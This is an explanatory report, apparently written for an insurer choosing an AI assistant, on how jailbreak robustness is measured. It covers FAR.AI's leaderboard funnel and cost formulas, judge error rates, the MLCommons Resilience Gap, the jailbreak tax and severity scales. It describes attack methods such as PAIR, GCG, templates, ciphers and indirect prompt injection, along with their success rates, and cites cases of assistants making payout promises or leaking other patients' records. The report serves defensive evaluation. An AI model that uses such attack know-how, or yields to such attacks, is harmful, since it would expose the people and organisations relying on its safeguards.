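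FAR.AI's leaderboard uses only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive ones because each requires its own search against the live model, which would have cost far too much across 1,500 attack variants and hundreds of goals. They note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. Defences that looked nearly perfect against static attacks have failed against adaptive ones. A rate of zero on a static test therefore shows that a model withstands known techniques, but is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who studies it.

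Static tests also become outdated because developers patch widely shared prompts. A model may block the exact wording in a public test but still be jailbroken by the same technique in different words. Timm and colleagues therefore rewrote most of the published techniques they used.

### The judge's mistakes

A judge can miss a successful attack or flag a harmless reply as a success. If t is the true success rate, m the share of real successes the judge misses, and f the share of failed attacks it wrongly flags, then on average

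observed rate = (1 − m) × t + f × (1 − t).

FAR.AI's evaluator uses a small OpenAI model to score how far a reply complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how much of an expected list of harmful content it contains. An attack counts as successful only if all three scores are high enough. To measure the evaluator's errors, Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts on 600 replies with labels assigned by hand by members of FAR.AI's red team. The evaluator missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes.

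With those error rates, a true success rate of 20% would appear as

0.764 × 20% + 0.023 × 80% = 17.1%,

and a true rate of 1% would appear as

0.764 × 1% + 0.023 × 99% = 3.0%.

The evaluator makes weak models look somewhat safer than they are and very strong models look less safe. The errors cancel at a true attack success rate of about 9%. The evaluator also shrinks the differences between strong models. If two models have true rates of 1% and 4%, it will report about 3.0% and 5.3%, so a fourfold difference looks less than twofold.

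Testers who know the error rates can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f).

Correcting for the judge's errors works well for high success rates but not for low ones. The 95% confidence interval for FAR.AI's false-positive rate is 1.1% to 4.4%, so an observed rate of 3% could mean a true rate of about 2.5%, or no successful attacks. When a test reports success rates of a few per cent, people should read every reply that the judge flagged, which is feasible because there will be few.

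The misses matter more for FAR.AI's headline result. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. With a miss rate of 23.6%, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of the requests to reach an observed 75%. In biology the evaluator missed a third of the real successes, so at that rate even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67%. These misses may partly explain why FAR.AI's random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of its four main models. They can't fully explain it, because ten expert-built jailbreaks reached the 75% threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted.

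They also argue that the errors don't affect the ranking, since the evaluator's error rates were similar across models. But the rate of missed successes could be measured only for the two weaker models, Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), because the samples from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real successes. The gap between the weak and strong models is probably too large to be due to evaluator errors. But nobody has shown that the evaluator is equally accurate for two strong models with similar attack success rates.

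Human labels can also be wrong. The labellers first marked as successful jailbreaks five GPT-5.5 replies that the evaluator had not flagged. When reviewers rechecked the five without knowing either verdict, they decided that none was a success. The review covered only replies on which the evaluator and the labellers disagreed, so any mistake they shared stayed in the data.

FAR.AI's sampling probably affects the miss rate too. For the two weaker models, it picked roughly equal numbers of replies that the evaluator had flagged and replies it had not. In an ordinary test most replies go unflagged, and the missed successes are among them, so the miss rate could be well above 23.6% and the false-positive rate below 2.3%. The insurer should measure its own judge's errors on a random sample of its own replies, adding extra flagged ones if successes are rare and weighting the results to correct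 for the addition.

A judge can reverse a ranking if its errors differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both fail half the time, and a judge that classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge's errors on the first system are mostly missed successes, so it reports an ASR of 46%. Its errors on the second are mostly false alarms, so it reports 60%. The reported rates differ by 14 points even though the systems are equally safe, and checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

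Changing the judge has also reversed the ranking of real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who scored one attack with two judges. A judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Different attacks can also fool judges in different ways. Some add strings of nonsense to a request, which may confuse the model into making up an answer that looks harmful but is useless to the attacker. One study had to filter out replies that contained only a technical marker, because its judge had counted them as successes.

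Their remedy is to report the judge's errors separately for each model and each type of attack. For the insurer, this means having people label a sample of replies from every configuration on its shortlist, because a sample from one won't show how the judge behaves on the others.

### How many attacks are enough

Suppose the insurer sends 200 attacks to each of two configurations, and 8 succeed against the first (4%) and 16 against the second (8%). With so few successes, chance alone could easily produce a difference this large, even though the second rate is twice the first. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 8% for the first configuration and about 5% to 13% for the second. The interval for the difference between them is roughly −0.6 to +8.6 percentage points, which includes zero.

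If the true rates are 4% and 8%, the insurer would need about 550 attacks on each configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of attacks needed.

Those calculations assume that the attacks are independent. Ten tries at each of twenty goals provide less evidence than one try at each of two hundred goals, because the ten tries at an easy goal will tend to succeed together. The Arena's millions of messages have the same limitation, since they come from a few thousand people. The insurer should add more goals before it adds more tries at each one, unless it wants to know what persistence achieves. It should also test every configuration on the same goals and compare the results goal by goal, so that differences in difficulty affect all of them alike.

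A measured success rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. If none of 200 independent attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an assistant that receives 1,000 such attacks a month would fail about 15 times.

A larger sample reduces only random error. If the judge makes more false alarms on one model than on another, or the testers allowed one attack 392 tries and the other only one, more data will narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

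### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons' Resilience Gap tries to address some of these problems by comparing each model's share of safe replies with and without attacks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for text models. Testers send 1,200 requests from twelve categories of harm, then apply every attack technique to every request and send the results. The same judge scores both rounds. Because the testers apply each technique once to each request, the score under attack is an average over attacks.

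In October 2025 MLCommons released version 0.5, a draft of the benchmark. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that under attack the share of safe replies fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models and 25.27 points across five models that also accept images. MLCommons grades these shares relative to a reference model, and 35 of the 39 text models received a lower grade under attack than on the plain requests. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that even without the attacks, no text model earned "Excellent" for safety, which requires unsafe replies to at most 0.1% of requests, and three earned "Very Good".

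These results are good evidence that testing with plain requests overstates how safe a model will be under attack. They are less useful for choosing between models, partly because a weak model can have a small gap between the two rates. For example, if one model gives safe replies to 98% of plain requests and 80% of attacks, and another to 70% and 60%, the second has the smaller gap (10 points against 18) but gives unsafe replies to twice as many attacks. The insurer should look at the rate under attack first and use the gap to decide what to fix.

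Goel and colleagues note that disguised requests may also confuse a model so badly that it gives safe replies more often than when the same requests are undisguised. A more capable replacement might understand the disguised requests and answer them.

The judge can also create a gap. In a test on 921 labelled items that included the attack techniques, the version 0.5 judge passed 17.1% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe replies as unsafe. Using the same judge for both rounds doesn't rule out a false gap, because its error rates may differ between them. Suppose it wrongly flagged 10% of safe replies to plain requests and 30% of safe replies to disguised ones. A model that never gave an unsafe reply would then show a gap of 20 points, about the average that MLCommons found. If the judge's error rates were the same in both rounds, they would make real gaps look smaller. MLCommons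 says the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

Averaging ASR over attacks can also hide important weaknesses. A model that resists nine techniques completely and always fails against the tenth has an average ASR of 10%, but anyone who knows the tenth can jailbreak it. MLCommons found that the effectiveness of each technique varied widely between models. Goel and colleagues say that the grades are not meant as an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

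The insurer could not look up its candidate models anyway, because MLCommons tested only open-weight models for this draft and withheld their names. MLCommons planned to publish version 1.0, with a more accurate judge and public leaderboards, in the first quarter of 2026, but in June 2026 it still listed version 0.5 as a draft release. The insurer's red team can use the same method by sending each goal with and without an attack, and keeping the results for each attack technique separate.

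## What a jailbreak costs the attacker and what it yields

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much time or money the attacker spent, or whether the result was useful to him. A fraudster has little reason to spend a week on a jailbreak that earns him fifty dollars, and someone who wants malware gains nothing from code that doesn't run.

### Robustness as a price

Security engineers have long measured a system's protection by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. In principle, anyone can read an encrypted message by trying every possible key. The cipher is good enough if trying the keys would cost far more than the message is worth.

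*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. In its example, an attacker asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times and writes it on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts records an ASR of 100% for both, although the second model took ten times the effort.

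Hours of work are another measure of effort, as in Gray Swan's first contest. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies reported that testers could jailbreak every system they tried, but that for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

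Estimates of the effort needed to jailbreak a model are less dependable than the work factor of a standard cipher, which cryptographers have spent years trying to lower. They reflect only the easiest attack anyone has tried so far, and once that attack is posted online, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past the newer model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

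### The risk-compute curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic operations a computer does. One TFLOP is a trillion of them. A model with N parameters needs roughly 2 × N × L FLOPs to process L tokens. The total includes the FLOPs used to run the target model, a second model that writes the attacks, and the judge.

They let the attacker send up to ten queries for each harmful request and stop at the first success. For each budget of λ queries, they calculate two quantities:

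- R(λ), the risk: the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within λ queries.
- C(λ), the compute: the average number of FLOPs spent per request by that point.

The risk-compute curve plots R against C as the budget grows. The compute to 50% risk is the smallest C(λ) at which R(λ) reaches 0.5. If R(λ) does not reach 0.5 within ten queries, the compute to 50% risk is recorded as infinite.

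One comparison from their results uses PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a second model reads the target's reply and rewrites the request. They ran it on 200 harmful requests, ten times over, against two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5:

| Model | ASR within ten queries | Compute to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 15.5 TFLOPs |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 97% | 38.9 TFLOPs |

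The two models have about the same ASR, but jailbreaking the larger one took two and a half times as much computation. Part of the difference comes from running a larger target. Replies in these experiments averaged about 180 to 320 tokens, so the larger model adds roughly 2 to 4 TFLOPs per query. Most of the 23.4 TFLOPs difference must come from something else, probably extra rounds of rewriting.

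The absolute figures are less trustworthy than the comparison. The paper's formula also includes the judge's compute in the attacker's total, and the judge is a model with 8 billion parameters that reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict. By that formula, a single verdict would take about 32 TFLOPs, which is more than the total of 15.5 TFLOPs reported for the smaller model.

Ehghaghi and colleagues say that users can change the 50% threshold. An insurer worried about leaked claim files would want to know how much compute it takes to reach 5% risk. It would also need a separate curve for each kind of harm, because in one of the tested models the compute needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold between categories, with cybercrime needing the least and harassment the most.

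Computation is the wrong measure of an attacker's effort on the insurer's own website, because the insurer pays for the model's replies. A policyholder who attacks the assistant spends time and may risk his account. The insurer's red team can draw the same curve with minutes on the horizontal axis. Suppose that after ten minutes the team has reached one of 20 goals on the first configuration and six on the second, but after two days it has reached 12 on each. The final ASR is the same, but a visitor who tries for only a few minutes is much less likely to succeed against the first. The insurer can also make attacks slower or riskier without changing the model, for example by limiting the number of messages per hour or requiring a login.

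### How FAR.AI tests for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's leaderboard expresses robustness in dollars. Timm and colleagues began with 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The rest strengthen an attack, for instance by adding a persona, encoding the text or sending a scripted follow-up. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the testers had to take a sample:

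1. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work.
2. They wrote 360 attack goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that are dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half are openly malicious.
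3. They tried all 1,500 attacks on eight goals per domain. An attack stayed in for a given model and domain if it worked on at least four of the eight.
4. They tried the survivors on 24 new goals in that domain and again kept those that worked on at least half.
5. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 goals. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

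This three-stage funnel saves money because its first stage takes 60,000 attempts per model, while testing every attack on every goal would take 540,000. The small first sample also loses few good attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has less than a 3% chance of failing on more than four of the eight goals and being dropped. If the true rate is 20%, the attack has about a 6% chance of getting through, but the later stages will almost certainly remove it.

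The results for the four main models were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; bound above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; bound above $14,000 |

On the two weaker models, the expert's attacks were far more likely than the random ones to be universal in at least one domain. The rates were 77% against 6.3% on Grok 4.5, and 46% against 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced attacker would therefore probably pay much less than the table suggests. The expert's attacks also worked across several domains more often. But they did best in the same domains as the random attacks, so the expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently, without finding new kinds.

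A newer model was not always harder to jailbreak. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in its predecessor, Grok 4.3, although the ten that the expert had found in biology were gone.

### From the number of finds to a dollar cost

The $58 and $278 are simple averages: what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, 63 finds at $58 each imply a total of about $3,700. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and would stop once he had it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost of a first find, for an attacker who tests candidates cheaply before spending more on the promising ones:

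cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × D.

- c is the average price of one attempt, worked out from the tokens it uses and the provider's prices.
- The square brackets give the average number of attempts per candidate. The attacker tries each one on 8 requests, and a share s of them do well enough to earn a full test on 103.
- N is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is roughly how many of them work. N ÷ W is how many the attacker goes through, on average, before finding one.
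- D is a correction for near-duplicates, equal to 1 if the working candidates are all different and larger if they are variations on the same idea.

The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With that many attempts, the attacker has at most about a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak whose true success rate is 75%, and about an 80% chance of accepting one whose true success rate is 85%.

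W is a count of candidates, each weighted by its chance of passing both tests, with a discount for intermediate success rates. A jailbreak with a measured ASR of exactly 75% counts for a little over a third as much as a fully reliable one.

To see how the parts fit together, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of the candidates pass the first test, W is 20 in a pool of 1,000, and D is 1.5. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate and goes through 50 candidates, so the cost is

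$0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5 ≈ $66.

The formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the search found nothing on either model. Without the cheap first test, the attacker would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. When Timm and colleagues varied this and their other assumptions, the dollar figures changed but the order of the models never did. The figures are therefore a better guide to which model is harder to jailbreak than to what anyone would pay.

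They are less dependable for comparing domains. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI describes cyber as the cheapest domain on Grok 4.5, at $24 per jailbreak. That figure is a simple average, which counts every universal jailbreak equally. The formula discounts marginal jailbreaks and near-duplicates, and it makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains where any were found, at $206.

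The correction for duplicates is also questionable because it probably overstates the effort of finding the first working attack. An attacker who draws candidates at random will find one just as soon whether the pool contains ten different working attacks or ten versions of the same one. Timm and colleagues argue that ten different attacks expose a model more than ten versions of one. That is true if the developer is about to patch something, since one fix might stop all ten versions.

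### What zero finds in 1,000 can show

FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share p of all random combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of drawing 1,000 and finding none would be (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of tries.

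A rate below 0.3% could still mean up to 300,000 jailbreaks in a space of 100 million combinations. Given the test result, an attacker is unlikely to find one quickly by random search, but some may still exist. The test also covers only combinations of these 67 techniques, and counts only jailbreaks that the automated evaluator would have scored at 75% or more. The evaluator misses some successes.

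The dollar bound comes from the same reasoning. With no finds, W would be zero and the formula would give an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set W to about 3, the most that the data allow. The result, about $14,200, is better understood as a lower limit on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, with 95% confidence, if one exists. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, but a lucky attacker could spend less. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would try about 333 candidates on average, but would have about a one in four chance of finding a jailbreak among the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost.

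The bound is the same for every model and domain without a find, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It therefore reflects the size of the test and gives no reason to prefer Claude Fable 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In biology, it doesn't separate any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracts harmful information in every domain, although the test had no find in biology on that model.

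### What the prices leave out

All these prices are for static attacks. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, explains in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. An adaptive attacker might find a jailbreak on one of the two strongest models for less than $14,000, or spend far more and fail.

The prices also cover only the search for a jailbreak, by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the labour of building that software, the attacker's own time, and the chance that the provider notices thousands of suspicious requests and closes the account. An attacker who gets an existing jailbreak may pay a different amount, since sellers can charge whatever buyers will pay and jailbreaks copied from forums are free.

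The leaderboard estimates the cost of a reusable jailbreak, but many attackers need only one success, which costs less. If each attempt costs c and works with probability p, independently of the others, the expected cost of one success is c ÷ p. At 5 cents an attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $5. A policyholder who wants a single written promise of payment doesn't even pay this, because the insurer pays for the tokens. He only has to type about 100 messages on average.

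The results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI ran its final round in the week of 13 July 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. FAR.AI plans to update the live leaderboard with each major release, so a buyer should look there for the exact version on offer and not assume that the July price of a jailbreak applies to a newer model.

### The Minimal Standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on what other developers already do. Each expected defence is publicly described and used in a commercial product, so a developer that fails can't claim the problem is unsolved.

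A model that fails the standard is clearly behind the best current practice, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks or to attacks in other domains. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

For the insurer, the standard works best as a warning sign. Timm and colleagues reason that developers have put the most effort into stopping biological weapons and hacking, so a model with weak safeguards there is probably weak elsewhere too. That seems fair, although they did not test it. But a model with strong safeguards there may still be weak elsewhere. There is no reason to expect a filter that reliably recognises weapons instructions to stop a promise to pay for a burst pipe. The insurer should be wary of a model that fails the standard, and should test its own rules just as thoroughly on one that passes.

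### Measuring the jailbreak tax

A successful jailbreak may still produce a poor answer. If the attacker has encoded the request or buried it in a long story, the model has to work out what is being asked as well as answer it. The resulting loss of quality is called the jailbreak tax.

Measuring it on harmful requests is difficult. Only an expert can tell whether instructions for a weapon are any good, and testers seldom have an unrestricted copy of the model to show what it could have done. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by using questions with known answers, mainly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology:

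1. They put the questions to the original model and recorded how many it answered correctly.
2. They made the model refuse the same questions, either by forbidding the subject in the system prompt or by training it on examples of refusals.
3. They applied a jailbreak to get it to answer again.
4. They checked what share of its new answers were correct, leaving out the questions it still refused.

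The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model has lost:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy.

A model that falls from 90% to 45% has therefore paid a tax of 50%.

The researchers could not retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they reworded the math problems to involve bombs and other alarming things, and the model's own safety training made it refuse. Because the odd wording alone might have confused the model, they also reworded the problems with unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only the problems that the model still answered correctly in this harmless form.

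Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, which would bring an accuracy of 90% down to about 7%. Filling the prompt with examples of answered questions reduced accuracy only slightly. PAIR, the rewriting attack, had one of the highest taxes on mathematics, even though Nikolić and colleagues told the attacking model to change only the text around the question. Attacks with very different taxes often had similar success rates, so a ranking by ASR would place them close together.

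The loss of accuracy came from the attacks rather than from the training to refuse. The best jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, which they could not have done if that training had destroyed the ability to answer.

### Stronger models lose less

These results come from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two models that are now old. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test, run at Anthropic on five newer Claude models. It used 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards for bounties or for government institutes. Averaged over all the jailbreaks and question sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%.

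Much of the difference seems to come from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that left Haiku 4.5 unable to read the question. Jailbreaks that relied on role-play or inserted instructions reduced the stronger models' performance very little. Longer jailbreaks generally reduced performance more than short ones.

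The two studies measure the tax slightly differently. Nikolić and colleagues counted only the questions that a model answered, while Zhu and colleagues counted all of them, so refusals and garbled replies raise their tax. But Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of phrasing the questions with each jailbreak and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would, which lowers the tax. Multiple-choice questions also make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%, but it removes 36% of the model's accuracy above the level expected from guessing.

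Even so, the newer result is the better guide for anyone choosing a model today. The quality of the jailbroken answers is what matters to a defender, and the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release, although the opposite conclusion would have been more convenient for Anthropic.

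The jailbreak tax still applies to some tasks. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions of recall. The average loss across models was 21.8% on the question set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. An attacker who wants an agent to carry out a long fraud may therefore get much less from a jailbreak than one who wants a fact. These results come from only five question sets and one agentic task, so the pattern is tentative.

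An attack can also be hard to find and still leave the answer almost intact. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated search for text that gets a request past a provider's filters. On 25 harmful biology requests, the text it found evaded Anthropic's filters 92% to 100% of the time. With this text added, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy on the science questions. Versions that were better at evading the filter did no more damage to the answers, probably because the model could ignore the added text and answer the underlying question.

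FAR.AI's evaluator did not check whether replies were correct, so its $58 price pays for answers that look specific, some of which may be wrong. Timm and colleagues argue that the models differed too much in the number of jailbreaks found for this omission to change the comparison. They are very likely right, since 63 jailbreaks were found at random on one model and none on another.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

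AI companies often disagree with the people who report jailbreaks about how serious those jailbreaks are. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to fix them. A shared severity scale would at least let both sides describe a jailbreak in the same terms.

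In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a framework for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the grade depends on the capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope, and how easy it is to deploy. He compares the framework to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

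Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale for cyber jailbreaks some months before, and it shows in more detail how such a rating can work. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the attacker beyond the tools he already has?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

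The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the sum is too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If the attacker gains no capability, the level is 0 and scoring stops.

The first two questions concern yield, and the other two concern the attacker's effort. The first question accounts for the jailbreak tax, because answers get a lower score if they need an expert to sort the good from the bad. Techniques that take less effort score higher. On the last question, a technique that anybody can find online gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

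Severity also changes over time, because it depends on what the attacker could do without the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A deployer that hosts a model much more capable than the free ones should therefore expect jailbreaks of that model to score higher.

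### When the quality of the answer doesn't matter

Neither scale, as it stands, covers the insurer's main worries. A customer who talks the assistant into promising a payout gains no technical capability, so the jailbreak would score 0 under Anthropic's draft. The draft also excludes fraud without a hacking element and tricks that reveal the system prompt. Those exclusions suit a developer worried about cyberattacks, but a deployer has to add its own measure of harm, such as the money it could lose or the number of customers affected.

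The jailbreak tax offers no protection against some of these harms. An embarrassing sentence takes no skill to write, and it does its damage as soon as somebody takes a screenshot. The chatbot that agreed to sell a Tahoe for one dollar did not need to reason well to do so. A model that has lost 92% of its mathematical ability can still insult a customer or promise to pay a claim in full.

The tax also matters little for stolen records. When the assistant looks up a stranger's claim, the facts come from the insurer's database, and the model only passes them on. A jailbreak that muddled the model's reasoning might stop it from making the right tool call, but the harm is done once the record appears on the screen.

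What a jailbreak yields matters much more to the company that tests its clients' computer security. An intruder who gets the company's assistant to write exploit code benefits only if the code works. The company's red team should run the code in a sealed test environment and record whether it does what the attacker wanted, because a judge that only reads the code may count it as a success when it looks right but doesn't work.

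At the clinic, a worse answer can do more harm than a better one. If a patient gets past the rules on dosage with a jailbreak that also damages the model's arithmetic, the model may give her a wrong dose with complete confidence. The clinic should rate that jailbreak as more severe for this reason, even though a scale based on the attacker's gain would rate it as less severe because of its poor output.

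## Why some models resist better than others

FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and none on Claude Fable 5. The two models differ in training, size, general ability and the filters around them, so a buyer can't tell from this result alone which differences caused the gap. Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing one and holding the rest fixed, but they have mostly done so on small models with downloadable weights.

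### Stages of training

Tulu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four copies of the 8-billion-parameter version. The base model had only been pre-trained. The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

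They tried three attacks on 200 harmful requests: the rewriting attack PAIR, GCG and a set of templates. GCG is a gradient attack, which uses the model's internal calculations to adjust a string of characters. The template attack puts the request into one of eight ready-made disguises. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten tries:

| Version of Tulu 3 | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
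|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model resisted best after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages undid much of that gain. Simple templates jailbroke the finished model, which most people would download, almost as often as they did the base model, although the attacks needed nearly three times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs included too few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers can make a model worse at judging when to refuse. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them. It also covers only one training recipe, and a developer who mixes safety examples into every stage might avoid the problem.

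Training aimed directly at safety gave mixed results. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is the open model Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75%, but barely changed the template attack's (86% to 83%) and raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used attacks written in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings that no person would write. The gains were large for harassment, but for cybercrime the template attack became more efficient per unit of computation. The likely reason for this difference is that safety training data covers some kinds of harm more than three times as heavily as others.

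An insurer that fine-tunes a model on its own claims letters adds another stage of training that doesn't teach the model to resist attacks. The insurer should repeat its attack tests afterwards, even if the developer's original model did well.

### Size

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. To succeed on half of the requests, GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the larger model as on the smaller one, while the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much.

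Most of the 20-fold increase probably comes from the compute needed to run a bigger model, rather than from greater resistance to jailbreaks. At each step, GCG runs the target on 128 candidate strings and also calculates a gradient, so a step on a model about 15 times as large takes about 15 times as much compute, even if the model is no harder to jailbreak. The success rates within ten tries are a better measure of resistance. GCG's fell from 99% to 73%, a real improvement, while the template attack's fell only from 99% to 94%.

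An attacker can also avoid the extra computation by searching for attack strings on a small model and using them on a large one. Strings found with GCG on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to the newer Qwen3-8B. More searching on the small model hardly raised that figure.

All these models are much smaller than the commercial ones an insurer would consider, so results at 7 billion parameters may not hold for a leading model. The template result is still a reason for caution, because the insurer's customers can copy a template from a forum, while a gradient attack requires model weights they don't have.

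### General capability

More capable models resisted attack slightly better on average in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compared models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies noted the same slight trend when he presented the data, but he called GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

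The attacks came from the contest that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes. In one example, a user persuades a medical assistant to open another patient's records. That is close to the insurer's main worry, but it differs from extracting weapons instructions from a chatbot.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which people attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in emails, files and web pages. The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, which squares to 0.096, almost exactly the Institute's figure. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the true link could be strong or there could be none.

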